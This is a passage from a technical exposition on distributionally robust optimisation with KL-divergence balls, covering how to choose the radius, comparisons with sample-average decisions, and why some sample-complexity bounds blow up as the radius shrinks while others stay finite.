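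Blanchet and Shapiro observe that a radius chosen to cover P usually falls in the bottom row. They recommend such a radius only to decision makers who expect future conditions to differ from the data by more than sampling noise. The chi-square rule with a fixed number of outcomes keeps the radius out of the bottom row because nρ stays constant, at 8.5 in the ten-outcome example. Under the method of types, nρ grows like K log n.

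### Can a ball improve on the ordinary method?

Lam turned this into a general objection in *On the Impossibility of Statistically Improving Empirical Optimization* (2021). He argues that in large samples, under smoothness conditions, no data-driven method, including distributionally robust methods, yields a better distribution of excess costs than the ordinary sample average decision.

The formula for x̂ shows why, at least for one variable. The excess cost is proportional to (Z + b)², where b is the shift caused by the ball. Suppose the decision maker's dislike of excess cost grows at least in proportion to the excess. This dislike is then a convex function of Z + b, symmetric about zero. Since Z is also symmetric about zero, the average dislike is lowest when b = 0. So even a decision maker who is averse to large excess costs should prefer no ball. The objection is correct on its own terms,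 and it rules out the common justification that a small ball around P̂ gives a lower expected cost in general.

Lam's result gives little guidance for small samples or large sets of options. Suppose option A always costs 0.15, and there are twenty risky options, each with a true loss probability of 0.2 and fifty independent records. At least one risky option almost always looks better than A by luck, so the sample average method picks a risky option 98.5% of the time, and its average excess cost is 0.049. With a ball of radius 1.92/50 around each empirical distribution, a risky option beats A only if its records show three losses or fewer. At least one does so 11% of the time, and the average excess cost falls to 0.005. With 5,000 records of each option, both methods choose A almost every time and the ball's advantage disappears, as Lam's result would suggest.

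The ball helps when many poor, noisy options compete with a safe one, but the same radius does harm when a single risky option is the best. With B as the only risky option, a loss probability of 0.1 and fifty records, the ball raises the average excess cost from 0.006 to 0.037, because using it leads to rejecting B three times out of four.

A second reply is that a robust method gives a cost estimate the decision maker can rely on, whereas the ordinary estimate is too low at least half the time. But a decision maker could keep the ordinary decision and get a reliable estimate by adding a margin to that decision's sample mean cost. *Smoothed $f$-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* argues that valid margins usually depend on a measure of how complex the set of cost functions is, which can be hard to compute and gives loose bounds. The smoothed KL ball needs no such measure, which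 is an advantage at very small failure probabilities, where the theory applies. At the 5% level and with a few decisions, a margin of two standard errors works about as well.

The third reply is that Lam's comparison assumes the future resembles the data. If the distribution shifts, the excess cost under P is the wrong thing to minimise.

### Experiments with Bayesian models

Shapiro and colleagues compared three rules for the radius in the newsvendor problem, where unmet demand cost 8 per unit and unsold stock cost 3. They used the method described earlier, which finds the worst case in a ball around each model in a parametric family and averages the results. The family here was the exponential distributions.

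The covering rule sets the radius to an estimate of the KL divergence of the true distribution from the model. The halving rule sets it to half that estimate. The matching rule uses the radius of the smallest ball that contains a distribution under which the best decision would still be best. The best decision is unknown, so the rule substitutes the sample average decision. The table gives averages over 200 data sets of 20 records each, first with demand from a truncated normal distribution, so that the exponential model is wrong, and then with exponential demand.

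| Method | Radius (wrong model) | Mean cost | Variance | Radius (right model) | Mean cost | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covering rule | 0.34 | 38.6 | 479 | 0.18 | 86.2 | 7,471 |
| Halving rule | 0.17 | 36.2 | 485 | 0.09 | 82.7 | 8,068 |
| Matching rule | 0.03 | 33.2 | 601 | 0.03 | 80.2 | 8,969 |
| Bayesian average, no ball | – | 32.2 | 833 | – | 80.2 | 10,774 |
| Sample average | – | 32.2 | 754 | – | 80.7 | 10,570 |
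| True distribution known | – | 31.0 | 641 | – | 77.7 | 9,761 |

When the model was wrong, the covering rule raised the mean cost by 20% over the Bayesian average and cut the variance by 43%. The matching rule gave a much better trade-off. It cut the variance by 17% with practically no increase in the mean when the model was right, and by 28% with a 3% higher mean when the model was wrong. No ball gave a lower mean cost than the Bayesian average in either setting, as large-sample theory predicts, although 20 records is a small sample.

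With only five records and the right model, the matching rule had a lower mean cost than the sample average, 87.6 against 91.5. Most of this improvement came from the model, since the Bayesian average without a ball reached 87.0. In a problem with three products and ten records, the covering rule gave an average radius of 1.05 and a mean cost of 255, against 198 for the matching rule and 190 for the sample average.

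The justification for the halving rule is weak. Shapiro and colleagues show that the true expected cost is at most the model's mean plus √(2ρ) standard deviations if ρ is half the mean squared relative difference between the true density and the model's. They then treat the KL divergence as approximately equal to the full mean square and conclude that half the covering radius is enough. But for small differences the KL divergence is approximately half the mean square, so their argument supports the covering radius itself. Halving still worked better in the experiments because a single cost does not require the ball to cover the true distribution.

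Shapiro and colleagues also found that their method gave a better trade-off between mean and variance than a KL ball around P̂ in almost all experiments. They attribute this to the outcomes that P̂ leaves out. They say that which approach to use for a general problem is an open question.

Dellaporta and colleagues use the posterior to define one set instead of averaging over many balls. The set contains every Q whose KL divergence from the model, averaged over the posterior, is at most a tolerance ε. For many standard models this is an ordinary KL ball around a single fitted model, with radius ε minus a known constant that depends on the posterior. When demand is normal with known standard deviation σ and posterior mean μₙ, the ball covers the true mean μ if its radius is at least (μ − μₙ)²/(2σ²). With a vague prior, 2n times this quantity has a chi-square distribution with one degree of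 freedom. The radius needed for 95% coverage in a one-parameter model is therefore 1.92/n, the same as the empirical-likelihood radius, and the ball includes distributions that give probability to unseen outcomes. This coverage result assumes that the model is correct.

In their newsvendor experiment, with normal demand and 20 records, Dellaporta and colleagues varied ε from 0.05 to 3. When each method could use only 25 or 100 random draws from the model, their method had a lower mean cost and a lower variance than the averaged-ball method. With 900 draws the two were about equal. The averaged-ball method has to split its draws between parameter values and outcomes. With 25 draws it has five outcomes for each of five parameter values, so each ball stops growing at a radius of log 5, about 1.6, and every larger ε gave the same decision.

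## Why many error bounds grow as the radius shrinks

When a ball guards against a shift, as with the second city in the running example, its radius stays fixed as records accumulate. Blanchet, Si and colleagues (2020), in *Distributional Robust Batch Contextual Bandits*, suggest estimating such a radius from the differences between places that already have data, and do this for a voting experiment with turnout records from several Michigan cities.

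More records still help, because they bring P̂ closer to P. The robust excess cost, which compares the learned decision with the best robust one, therefore goes to zero. Blanchet and colleagues point out that a more demanding measure, the regret relative to the best decision for each distribution in the ball, does not. At radius 0.0444 the ball around B's true model contains loss probabilities from about 0.024 to 0.2, so B can cost 0.05 more than A, and A can cost 0.126 more than B, however much data we have from the first city.

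Many published bounds on the robust excess cost contain a factor of 1/ρ, so they go to infinity as the ball shrinks.

### From a learned decision to a gap between robust costs

Let R(x) be the robust cost of decision x over the ball around P, and R̂(x) its robust cost over the ball around P̂. Let x̂ minimise R̂, and let x* minimise R. Adding and subtracting the same terms gives

R(x̂) − R(x*) = [R(x̂) − R̂(x̂)] + [R̂(x̂) − R̂(x*)] + [R̂(x*) − R(x*)].

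The middle bracket is at most zero because x̂ minimises R̂. Each of the other two is at most the largest gap between R and R̂ over all decisions. Therefore

robust excess cost ≤ 2 · max over x of |R̂(x) − R(x)|.

*Towards Theoretical Understandings of Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Yang, Zhang and Zhang, 2021) and many other papers start from this inequality because it replaces a question about the chosen decision with one about estimating robust costs. The factor of two is unnecessary in the running example, where A's cost is certain and only B's robust cost can be misjudged. At radius 0.0444, B's robust cost is 0.2, and the decision maker wrongly prefers B to A only if the estimate of B's robust cost falls below 0.15.

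The gap for a single decision comes from the dual formula. Let g(λ) = λ log E_P[exp(c/λ)] + λρ, and let ĝ be the same function with P̂ in place of P. The robust costs are the minima of g and ĝ. If ĝ has its minimum at λ̂, then R(x) ≤ g(λ̂), so R(x) − R̂(x) is at most g(λ̂) − ĝ(λ̂). The same step with the roles reversed covers the other sign. The term λρ cancels in the difference, which leaves

|R̂(x) − R(x)| ≤ max over λ of λ · |log( E_P̂[exp(c/λ)] / E_P[exp(c/λ)] )|.

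The maximum only needs to cover values of λ that could be optimal for P or P̂, so the next step is to bound those values.

### The optimal λ is at most M/ρ

Suppose that costs lie between 0 and M. Then exp(c/λ) is at least 1, its logarithm is at least 0, and so g(λ) ≥ λρ for every λ. At the optimal λ*, g equals the robust cost, which cannot exceed M. So λ*ρ ≤ M, and

λ* ≤ M/ρ.

The argument uses only the range of the costs, so it holds for P̂ as well as P. Blanchet and colleagues give the same proof for rewards. *Doubly Robust Distributionally Robust Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Kallus, Mao and colleagues, 2022) uses the same limit with M = 1.

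The limit M/ρ on λ* is correct but very loose at small radii. The expansion for small balls gives λ* ≈ s/√(2ρ), which grows like 1/√ρ instead of 1/ρ. For option B at radius 0.001, λ* is 6.97, while M/ρ is 1,000.

### The usual argument

The usual argument multiplies the largest possible λ by the largest possible error in the logarithm, even though the two cannot occur together.

It helps to subtract M from the cost inside both exponentials, which leaves their ratio unchanged. Let u = exp((c − M)/λ), which lies between 0 and 1 and increases with the cost. The logarithm of a ratio of two positive numbers is at most their difference divided by the smaller one, so

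λ · |log(E_P̂[u]/E_P[u])| ≤ λ · |E_P̂[u] − E_P[u]| / min(E_P̂[u], E_P[u]).

For the numerator, we can use the fact that the average of an increasing function with values between 0 and 1 cannot differ between P̂ and P by more than the largest difference between their cumulative distribution functions. By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, that difference is at most

Δ = √(log(2/β)/(2n))

with probability at least 1 − β. The same Δ covers every λ at once.

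The denominator brings in the smallest positive probability. If M is the highest cost that P allows, u equals 1 whenever the cost is M, so E_P[u] is at least the probability of that event and hence at least p_min. If Δ is no more than p_min/2, the smaller of the two averages is at least p_min/2. Substituting M/ρ for λ gives

|R̂(x) − R(x)| ≤ (M/ρ) · 2Δ/p_min,

which is of order M/(ρ·p_min·√n).

With M = 1, ρ = 0.001, n = 1,000 and 95% confidence, Δ = √(3.689/2000) = 0.043 and M/ρ = 1,000. Their product is 43, and dividing it by the average of u, which is at most 1, cannot make the bound smaller. With option B's p_min of 0.1, the bound is about 860. The bound is uninformative because two numbers between 0 and 1 can differ by at most 1.

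The factor 1/ρ greatly increases the sample complexity, the number of records needed for a given accuracy. Even with the denominator set to 1, the argument requires about 738 million records to bring the gap below 0.05 at this radius. Without the factor, it would require 738.

### What happens at radius zero

At ρ = 0 the robust cost is the ordinary expected cost, so the gap is the difference between the mean costs under P̂ and P. The cost is an increasing function with values between 0 and 1, so the inequality above limits the gap to Δ, or 0.043. A ball of radius 0.001 is almost the same as no ball, but its bound is at least a thousand times as large as Δ.

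The robust cost itself does not jump in this way. For costs between 0 and M, Pinsker's bound puts the robust cost between the mean and the mean plus M√(ρ/2), and this holds for the ball around P̂ as well as the ball around P. The two margins over the mean therefore differ by at most M√(ρ/2), so

|R̂(x) − R(x)| ≤ MΔ + M√(ρ/2).

At radius 0.001 the right-hand side is 0.065, so the figure of 43 is an artefact of the proof.

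Yang and colleagues note that their own bounds become infinite as the radius goes to zero. They explain this with a one-step problem in which the range of the dual variable grows without limit and magnifies the estimation error. They then derive an alternative bound using the ordinary expected costs as an intermediate step, as above.

The table compares the arguments for n = 1,000 and 95% confidence. The last column gives the largest gap for option B when the observed loss frequency is within 0.043 of the true 0.1.

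| Radius | Usual argument, denominator set to 1 | Comparison through the means | Largest gap for option B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.267 | 0.071 |
| 0.01 | 4.3 | 0.114 | 0.052 |
| 0.001 | 43 | 0.065 | 0.046 |
| 0.0001 | 430 | 0.050 | 0.044 |
| 0 | infinite | 0.043 | 0.043 |

The comparison through the means handles the limit ρ → 0, but at a fixed radius its second term does not shrink with n, so it cannot be used to show that the learner approaches the best robust decision. We could take the smaller of the two bounds at each radius. With 1,000 records, this combined bound is largest at a radius of about 0.14, where both bounds are about 0.31. Halving that maximum takes roughly 42 times as many records, compared with four times for the error of ordinary learning. A good bound has to stay finite as ρ → 0 and shrink like 1/√n at every radius, which requires analysing λ and the logarithm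 together.

This growth is common outside this simple setting. *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences* finds it in earlier bounds for a related family of divergences, again because a dual variable ranges over an interval that lengthens as the ball shrinks. For multi-stage problems, *ORVIT* (2025) still has a bound proportional to 1/(ρ√p_min), while *Near-Optimal Sample Complexities of Divergence-based S-rectangular Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports bounds that, unlike earlier ones, stay finite as the radius goes to zero.

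### Learning a policy from logged data

Two papers on the same one-step problem show that the factor that grows as the radius shrinks depends on the method of proof. A firm has records of its customers, the offer each received, and what each then spent. It wants a policy, a rule that assigns an offer to each customer based on their characteristics. The records do not show what a customer would have spent after a different offer. The firm also plans to use the policy in a new market, where the mix of customers and their responses may differ, so it looks for the policy with the highest expected reward under the worst distribution in a KL ball.

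Blanchet and colleagues assume that the firm knows how likely it was to make each offer to each kind of customer. To evaluate a policy, they keep the records in which the firm made the offer the policy would have made, and weight each by one over the probability of that offer. If the firm chose among four offers at random, each matching record gets a weight of four. They then rescale the weights to sum to one and put the weighted rewards into the dual formula.

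Their bound on the robust excess cost, here a shortfall in reward, does not contain the radius. When rewards take finitely many values, it has the form

constant · M/(p_min·η·√n) · (a term for the size of the policy set, the number of reward values and the confidence level).

Here η is the lowest probability with which the firm made any offer to any kind of customer, and p_min is the smallest probability of any reward value given the customer and the offer. For continuous rewards, the lowest value of the reward density replaces p_min. Blanchet and colleagues say that the bound is the same for every radius. They also prove that λ is at most M/ρ, but they use this to show that the estimated value of a policy is approximately normal in large samples. To bound the excess cost, they compare the two reward distributions directly, through their quantiles or their total variation distance, without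 multiplying by the largest λ.

They also prove a lower bound for problems with two possible actions and any radius up to 0.226. For every learning method, there is a distribution under which the average robust excess cost is at least M/(100√n) times a measure of the size of the policy set, provided n is at least the square of that measure. The error therefore does not vanish as the ball shrinks, which is what one would expect if the problem turns into ordinary learning.

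A bound that doesn't include the radius can still be very loose. With two policies, rewards of 0 or 1, a p_min of 0.1, and a firm that chose between two offers by tossing a coin, the theorem applies at 95% confidence only if there are at least about 74 million records. Its assumptions also exclude a riskless choice like option A, because every action must produce every reward value with probability at least p_min. The bound is useful for showing how the error scales with the radius and the sample size, but it is a poor guide to how many records a firm needs.

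Kallus and colleagues estimate the probabilities of the firm's past offers instead of assuming the firm knows them. They also predict exp(−reward/λ) from the customer and the offer, for every λ in the possible range. A doubly robust estimate combines the two so that its error depends on the product of their errors. If both errors shrink faster than n^(−1/4), the error of the combined estimate is still of order 1/√n.

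Their bound does contain the radius. With rewards between 0 and 1, its main term is

constant · 1/(ρ·p_min·η·√n) · (policy-set term + 1/(ρλ_min²) + confidence term),

where λ_min is the smallest optimal λ over all the policies. The leading 1/ρ is the upper limit on λ from the usual argument. For continuous rewards the lowest density again replaces p_min, up to a constant factor at small radii. A further term, the product of the two estimation errors, also carries a factor of 1/(ρ·p_min).

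At small radii, the whole bound grows like 1/ρ, not 1/ρ², despite the second 1/ρ inside the brackets. This is because λ_min is approximately s/√(2ρ), where s is the smallest standard deviation of the reward over the policies, so 1/(ρλ_min²) approaches 2/s², or about 22 if s is 0.3. The bound does not apply if the ball is large enough to push some policy's expected reward down to its lowest possible value, because λ_min is then zero and the theorem requires it to be positive.

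Kallus and colleagues do not discuss what happens to the bound as the radius goes to zero. They compare their result with the earlier one mainly on whether the firm must know its past offer probabilities, and they present their single proof for discrete and continuous rewards as an advantage. Their result is more general in both respects, but its bound behaves worse at small radii. The earlier proof does not carry over directly because a doubly robust estimate can give some observed rewards a negative weight. The estimate is then not an average under any probability distribution, so the proof's comparison of quantiles does not apply without changes.

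Their simulations give no sign that small balls are harder. With five actions, normally distributed rewards and radii of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the doubly robust estimate of a policy's robust value was more accurate than the simple weighted one once there were enough records. It could be less stable when records were few, the offer probabilities were unknown and the radius was large. Policies learned by the doubly robust method improved the robust value by about 1% at radius 0.1, and by less at the larger radii. This is weak evidence about the limit of small radii, since 1/ρ is only 10 at the smallest radius they tried.

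## Why the error stays bounded as the radius goes to zero

The robust cost approaches the ordinary expected cost as the ball shrinks. Wang, Si and colleagues (2023) therefore argue in *Sample Complexity of Variance-Reduced Distributionally Robust Q-Learning* that a method that ignores a small enough ball already gives nearly the right answer, so the number of records needed for a given accuracy should settle at a finite value. They found that all earlier bounds for KL balls in robust reinforcement learning, the setting they study, grew without limit as the radius shrank.

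The same reasoning applies to a single decision. As before, R and R̂ are the robust costs over the balls around P and P̂, and costs lie between 0 and M. Three arguments bound the gap between R̂ and R without a factor of 1/ρ. At a fixed radius, each gives a tighter bound than the one before, but the last needs an assumption about rare outcomes.

### Staying close to the mean

The shortest argument is the comparison through the means from the previous section, which limits the gap to

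MΔ + M√(ρ/2),

where Δ is the sampling error in the cumulative distribution function, 0.043 for 1,000 records at 95% confidence. At ρ = 0 this is the ordinary error of learning a mean, but the second term does not shrink as records accumulate.

Taking the smaller of this bound and the usual one, which is at best MΔ/ρ, helps only a little. The two cross at a radius of order Δ^(2/3), where both are of order MΔ^(1/3). Since Δ is proportional to 1/√n, a guarantee that holds at every radius shrinks only like n^(−1/6). With M = 1, about 30 million records bring the combined bound below 0.05 at all radii, whereas 738 are enough to get the same accuracy for an ordinary expected cost.

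### Letting the large factor cancel

By the dual formula, the gap is at most the largest value of λ·|log(E_P̂[exp(c/λ)]/E_P[exp(c/λ)])| over the optimal values of λ. When λ is large, the exponential can hardly vary, but the usual proof bounds the two factors separately and treats the exponential as if it could fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

Since costs lie between 0 and M, exp(c/λ) lies between 1 and exp(M/λ), and it increases with the cost. Its averages under P̂ and P therefore differ by at most (exp(M/λ) − 1)Δ. Both averages are at least 1, so the logarithm of their ratio is no larger than their difference. Multiplying by λ gives

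λ·|log(E_P̂[exp(c/λ)]/E_P[exp(c/λ)])| ≤ λ(exp(M/λ) − 1)·Δ.

For large λ, exp(M/λ) − 1 is close to M/λ, and the factor λ cancels. The whole expression tends to MΔ.

At radius 0.001, with M = 1 and 1,000 records, the usual argument gave a bound of 43 and allowed λ to be as large as 1,000. At λ = 1,000, the new expression is only 1,000 × (e^0.001 − 1) × 0.043, or 0.043. At option B's optimal λ of 6.97 it is 0.046, which matches the largest gap that can occur for B at this radius.

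The factor λ(exp(M/λ) − 1) falls as λ rises, so only small values of λ are a problem. The optimal λ for P̂ can be small by chance even when the ball is tiny. If the records of B contain no loss, the optimal λ is zero and the expression above is infinite.

A short extra step deals with this. Let g and ĝ be the dual functions for P and P̂, whose minima are R and R̂. The slope of ĝ at λ is ρ minus the divergence of the tilted distribution from P̂, so it is never more than ρ. Suppose the minimum of ĝ lies below some threshold λ₀. Moving from the minimum up to λ₀ raises ĝ by at most λ₀ρ, and the same holds for g. We can therefore compare the two functions at λ₀ instead of at the troublesome small value, and pay at most λ₀ρ for the move. Whatever the optimal values are,

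|R̂ − R| ≤ λ₀(exp(M/λ₀) − 1)·Δ + λ₀ρ for every λ₀ > 0.

At radius 0.001, λ₀ = 5 gives a bound of 0.053. As the radius goes to zero, we can let λ₀ grow slowly enough that λ₀ρ vanishes, so the bound tends to MΔ. The argument assumes nothing about the distribution except the range of the costs. If we take the smaller of this bound and MΔ/ρ, the rate that holds at every radius improves from n^(−1/6) to n^(−1/4), and about 350,000 records now bring the bound below 0.05.

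At a fixed radius the bound still converges slowly. For λ₀ρ to vanish, λ₀ must shrink as n grows, but exp(M/λ₀) then grows so fast that λ₀ can shrink only in proportion to M/log n. This leaves an error of order Mρ/log n.

### Centring the weights

The wasteful step in the second argument is replacing the average of exp(c/λ) by its smallest possible value, 1. At radius 1, the average for option B is 2.9. The third argument keeps the average. Define

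h = exp(c/λ) / E_P[exp(c/λ)],

which is the ratio of the tilted distribution to P. Its average under P is exactly 1, and its average under P̂ is the ratio inside the logarithm. If that average is close to 1, its logarithm is close to E_P̂[h] − 1, so the gap is roughly the size of

E_P̂[λ(h − 1)].

The centred weight λ(h − 1) has mean zero under P, so its average over the records is pure sampling error. When λ is large, h is approximately 1 + (c − m)/λ, where m is the mean cost. The centred weight then approaches c − m, and the error in the robust cost approaches the error in an ordinary sample mean.

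For option B the centred weight takes one value if a loss occurs and another if it does not.

| Radius | Centred weight, loss | Centred weight, no loss | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | −0.100 | 0.300 |
| 0.001 | 0.953 | −0.106 | 0.318 |
| 0.01 | 1.064 | −0.118 | 0.355 |
| 0.1 | 1.383 | −0.154 | 0.461 |
| 1 | 1.968 | −0.219 | 0.656 |
| 2 | 1.648 | −0.183 | 0.549 |
| 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

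At radius 0.001, λ is 6.97 and h − 1 is 0.137 for a loss. Their product is close to 0.9, which is the cost of a loss minus the mean cost. The radius in the last row exceeds B's saturation radius of 2.30, so the robust cost there is 1 regardless of the exact loss probability.

The standard deviations in the table determine the error in large samples. Blanchet and colleagues prove a central limit theorem for the estimated robust value of a policy. When every record is usable without reweighting, the limiting variance is λ² times the variance of the centred weight h. With 1,000 records, the standard error of B's robust cost is about 0.0100 at radius 0.001, compared with 0.0095 for its mean cost, so a small ball barely reduces accuracy. The standard error rises to 0.021 at radius 1, and B's robust cost is hardest to estimate at radii around 1.

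### A bound for finite samples

A central limit theorem gives no guarantee at any particular n. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (Wang, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) proves a guarantee for finite n. The paper considers a sequence of decisions with rewards, but most of the proof concerns a single step and translates directly to one decision with costs.

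They begin by requiring enough records for every possible outcome to show up at no less than three quarters of its true frequency. By a Chernoff bound, an outcome with probability p fails this with probability at most exp(−np/32). With K possible outcomes and an allowed failure probability of β, it is enough that

n ≥ (32/p_min)·log(K/β).

For option B at 95% confidence this is about 1,180 records. Any nonnegative quantity then has an average under P̂ of at least three quarters of its average under P. In particular E_P̂[h] ≥ 3/4, so |log E_P̂[h]| is at most 4/3 of |E_P̂[h] − 1|, and

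|R̂ − R| ≤ (4/3)·max |E_P̂[λ(h − 1)]|,

where λ takes only two values, the optimal ones for P and for P̂. If either of them is zero it contributes nothing, because P̂ and P now allow the same outcomes and so have the same highest cost.

Next they bound the centred weight itself. Let v = λ log E_P[exp(c/λ)], the penalised cost, which lies between the lowest and highest possible costs. An outcome that cost exactly v would have h = 1. As a function of the cost, h has slope h/λ, so by the mean value theorem λ(h − 1) equals c − v multiplied by the value of h at some cost between c and v. That value is at most the larger of h and 1. And h cannot exceed 1/p_min, because the tilted probability of an outcome is its probability under P multiplied by h, and no probability exceeds 1. Therefore

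|λ(h − 1)| ≤ (range of costs)/p_min.

The right-hand side contains no λ. Subtracting 1 does not affect the comparison of P̂ with P, because both distributions sum to one. Without the subtraction, the best available bound would be λ/p_min, which grows as the ball shrinks.

With the weight bounded, Bernstein's inequality applies. It limits the error of a sample average using both the variance and the range of the variable. If σ is the standard deviation of the centred weight under P, then for a fixed λ, with probability at least 1 − β,

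|E_P̂[λ(h − 1)]| ≤ σ·√(2 log(2/β)/n) + 2·(range of costs)·log(2/β)/(3·p_min·n).

The variance controls the main term, and p_min affects the range only through a remainder that shrinks like 1/n. For option B with 10,000 records, this inequality and the factor of 4/3 give a bound of 0.015 at radius 0.001, about the same as the second argument. At radius 1 they give 0.027, while the second argument gives 0.086.

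These figures treat λ as fixed in advance. The optimal λ for P is fixed, but the optimal λ for P̂ depends on the same records, so Bernstein's inequality does not apply to it directly. The solution is to apply the inequality at a fixed grid of λ values and show that every other λ is close to a grid point. In the single-decision version, the grid runs from 0 to nM with spacing M/(nC), where C = 3 + 2 log(1/p_min). Moving λ by one spacing changes the centred weight by at most M/(n·p_min), which is no larger than the existing remainder.

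The optimal λ tends to infinity as the ball shrinks, so a grid of finite values reaching up to M/ρ would need more and more points. The grid therefore also includes λ = ∞, where the centred weight is c − m. For any λ above nM, the centred weight differs from this limit by at most 2M/n, so one extra function covers all such λ and the number of grid points does not depend on the radius.

The inequality must hold at every grid point simultaneously, which loosens the bound. With 1,000 records and a p_min of 0.1, the grid has about 7.6 million points, so the logarithm in the bound rises from 3.7 to 19.5, which multiplies the main term by about 2.3. The constants in the published version are larger still because it must also cover value functions that depend on the data. For two states, one action, a p_min of 0.1 and 95% confidence, its sample-size condition requires about 40,000 samples for each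 state-action pair. The proof explains how the error scales, but the table of standard deviations is a much better guide to its size.

### Finite limits and correct limits

A bound can stay finite as the radius goes to zero and still be far too large there. The centred weight shows how this happens. Its absolute value is at most the range of costs times the larger of h and 1, so its mean square is at most the range squared times 1 + E_P[h²]. The average of h² under P equals the average of h under the tilted distribution, which is at most 1/p_min. Hence

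σ ≤ (range of costs)·√(1 + 1/p_min)

at every radius. Putting this into Bernstein's inequality gives an error of order M/√(p_min·n), with no radius in it at all. But the factor 1/√p_min is still there at ρ = 0, where the problem is to learn an ordinary mean and the error is of order M/√n however rare the rarest outcome is. If p_min is 0.001, the bound overstates the number of records at radius zero by a factor of about a thousand.

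Several results that remove the divergence have a finite limit of this kind. Wang, Si and colleagues proved the first KL bound in robust reinforcement learning whose sample complexity does not depend on the radius. It is proportional to 1/p_min³, a factor that does not appear in bounds for ordinary reinforcement learning. Even when p_min is 0.1, this factor is 1,000 at radius zero. Their theorem establishes only that the sample complexity stays finite, although they write that it converges to that of the ordinary problem. The theorem also assumes a radius below p_min/24, which for option B would be 0.0042. The bound of Blanchet and colleagues for logged data also keeps a factor of 1/p_min at every radius. A bound with the same value at every radius has to be large enough for the hardest one, so it is too large at zero unless all radii are equally hard.

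To get the correct limit, a proof must use the fact that the worst distribution approaches P as the ball shrinks. Wang, Bastian and colleagues do this through H, the largest value of h at the optimal λ. They show that H is at most each of

1/p_min, 1 + √(ρ/2)/p_min, and exp(1 + ρ/p_min).

The first limit is the one used above. The second comes from applying Pinsker's inequality to a single outcome, whose probability can change by at most √(ρ/2). This second limit tends to 1 as the radius goes to zero. At radius 0.001, it shows that H for option B is at most 1.22, and the true value is 1.14.

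They then bound the variance of the centred weight. At the optimal λ, an outcome whose cost equalled the robust cost R would have h = e^ρ, as the dual formula shows directly. Measuring how far h departs from e^ρ, with the mean value theorem again, gives

σ² ≤ H·Var_Q(c) + e^(2ρ)·E_P[(c − R)²],

where Q is the worst distribution. As the radius goes to zero, H tends to 1, Q tends to P, and R tends to the mean cost. Both terms approach s², the ordinary variance of the cost, so σ is at most about √2·s. The main term of the error is then of the same order as in ordinary learning and does not contain p_min.

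For option B at radius 0.001, this inequality gives σ ≤ 0.45, while the true value is 0.318. The published version rounds the constants up for convenience and gives a bound of 3.6. The rounding does not affect the rate, but it makes the bound too loose for planning a sample size.

The third limit on H determines how long the ordinary rate lasts. As long as ρ is at most p_min, H stays below e², about 7.4. This is close to the truth. For a rare loss with probability p, the worst distribution multiplies that probability by approximately the number a that solves

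a log a − a + 1 = ρ/p.

When the radius equals the probability, a is e (about 2.7), and when the radius is a hundred times the probability, a is about 38. So whether a ball counts as small for statistical purposes depends on the probability of the rarest outcome, as it did for the expansion of the robust cost.

Unlike the second argument, the third requires a sample size of order 1/p_min even at radius zero, where ordinary learning has no such requirement. If the rarer of two outcomes has probability one in a million, the third argument requires more than 100 million samples. The second gives a useful bound at radius 0.001 with a thousand samples, because such a rare outcome can have little effect when the ball is so small.

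*The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences* also obtains the correct limit, with a different argument, for losses that are either 0 or 1 and for divergences that restrict large reweightings more than KL does. With such losses the robust cost depends only on the loss probability, so the paper does not need to estimate a dual variable and instead measures how steeply the worst-case probability rises with the nominal one. For the chi-squared divergence, an accuracy of ε requires on the order of (1 + ρ)/ε² records, up to logarithms and a factor for the size of the set of decisions, and this reduces to the ordinary rate at ρ = 0.

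For KL balls, differentiating the two-outcome equation for the worst-case probability q shows that the slope dq/dp equals the difference between the two centred weights. For option B, the slope is 1.06 at radius 0.001 and 2.19 at radius 1, so an error of 0.01 in the loss probability produces an error in the robust cost of about 0.011 at the smaller radius and 0.022 at the larger one.

### Rare losses and large balls

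The slope can be far steeper when the loss is rarer. Suppose an option costs 1 with probability 0.001 and nothing otherwise. At radius 1 its robust cost is 0.221, so the worst distribution gives each loss 221 times its nominal weight. The centred weight is 39 for a loss and has a standard deviation of 1.23, compared with 0.032 for the cost itself. By the same formula, estimating the mean cost with a standard error of 0.01 takes 10 records, while estimating the robust cost that accurately takes about 15,000.

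This difficulty is inherent in the problem rather than a result of the proof technique. With 1,000 records of this option, the data contain no losses 37% of the time, one loss 37% of the time and two losses 18% of the time. The estimated robust costs are 0, 0.22 and 0.25 respectively, so most of the error comes from not knowing whether the loss can happen at all. Wang, Si and colleagues likewise note that at least 1/p_min samples are needed, because an accurate worst case requires knowing every possible outcome. At radius 0.001 the same option has a robust cost of 0.0027, so missing the loss entirely causes almost no error.

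If losses can be arbitrarily rare, more data reduce the error very slowly. For example, a loss with probability 1/n has about a 37% chance of not appearing in n records, in which case its estimated cost is zero. At radius 1, its true robust cost is 0.221 for n = 1,000 and still 0.095 for n = 1,000,000. Guaranteeing a gap below 0.05 at this radius, whatever the loss probability, would take at least 26 billion records. At radius 0.01, about 40 records are enough to remove this particular obstacle.

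These figures match the ρ/log n rate from the second argument, so the slowness comes from KL balls, at least for estimates built from P̂. *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences* leaves the KL rate open and suggests that the number of records needed may grow faster than any power of 1/ε. In the example it does, roughly like exp(ρ/ε). An assumption on p_min restores the 1/√n rate because it rules out losses too rare for the sample to reveal. p_min belongs in these bounds for this reason, and it matters more as the radius grows, until the ball contains a distribution that gives the worst outcome probability 1. Beyond that point the decision maker only needs to know which outcomes are possible. Wang, Bastian and colleagues note that the number of records needed is then of order 1/p_min and no longer depends on the accuracy.

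A decision maker can check for the problem by computing the centred weights from the records, using the estimated λ. Their standard deviation divided by √n estimates the standard error of the robust cost. For 1,000 records of option B with 100 losses, at radius 0.1, the estimated robust cost is 0.257 with a standard error of 0.015. If one or two records account for most of the variance, the estimate depends heavily on them and the normal approximation is poor. The check cannot detect a loss that is missing from the data. If the records contain no losses, every centred weight is zero, and so is the estimated standard error.

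## Decisions taken in sequence

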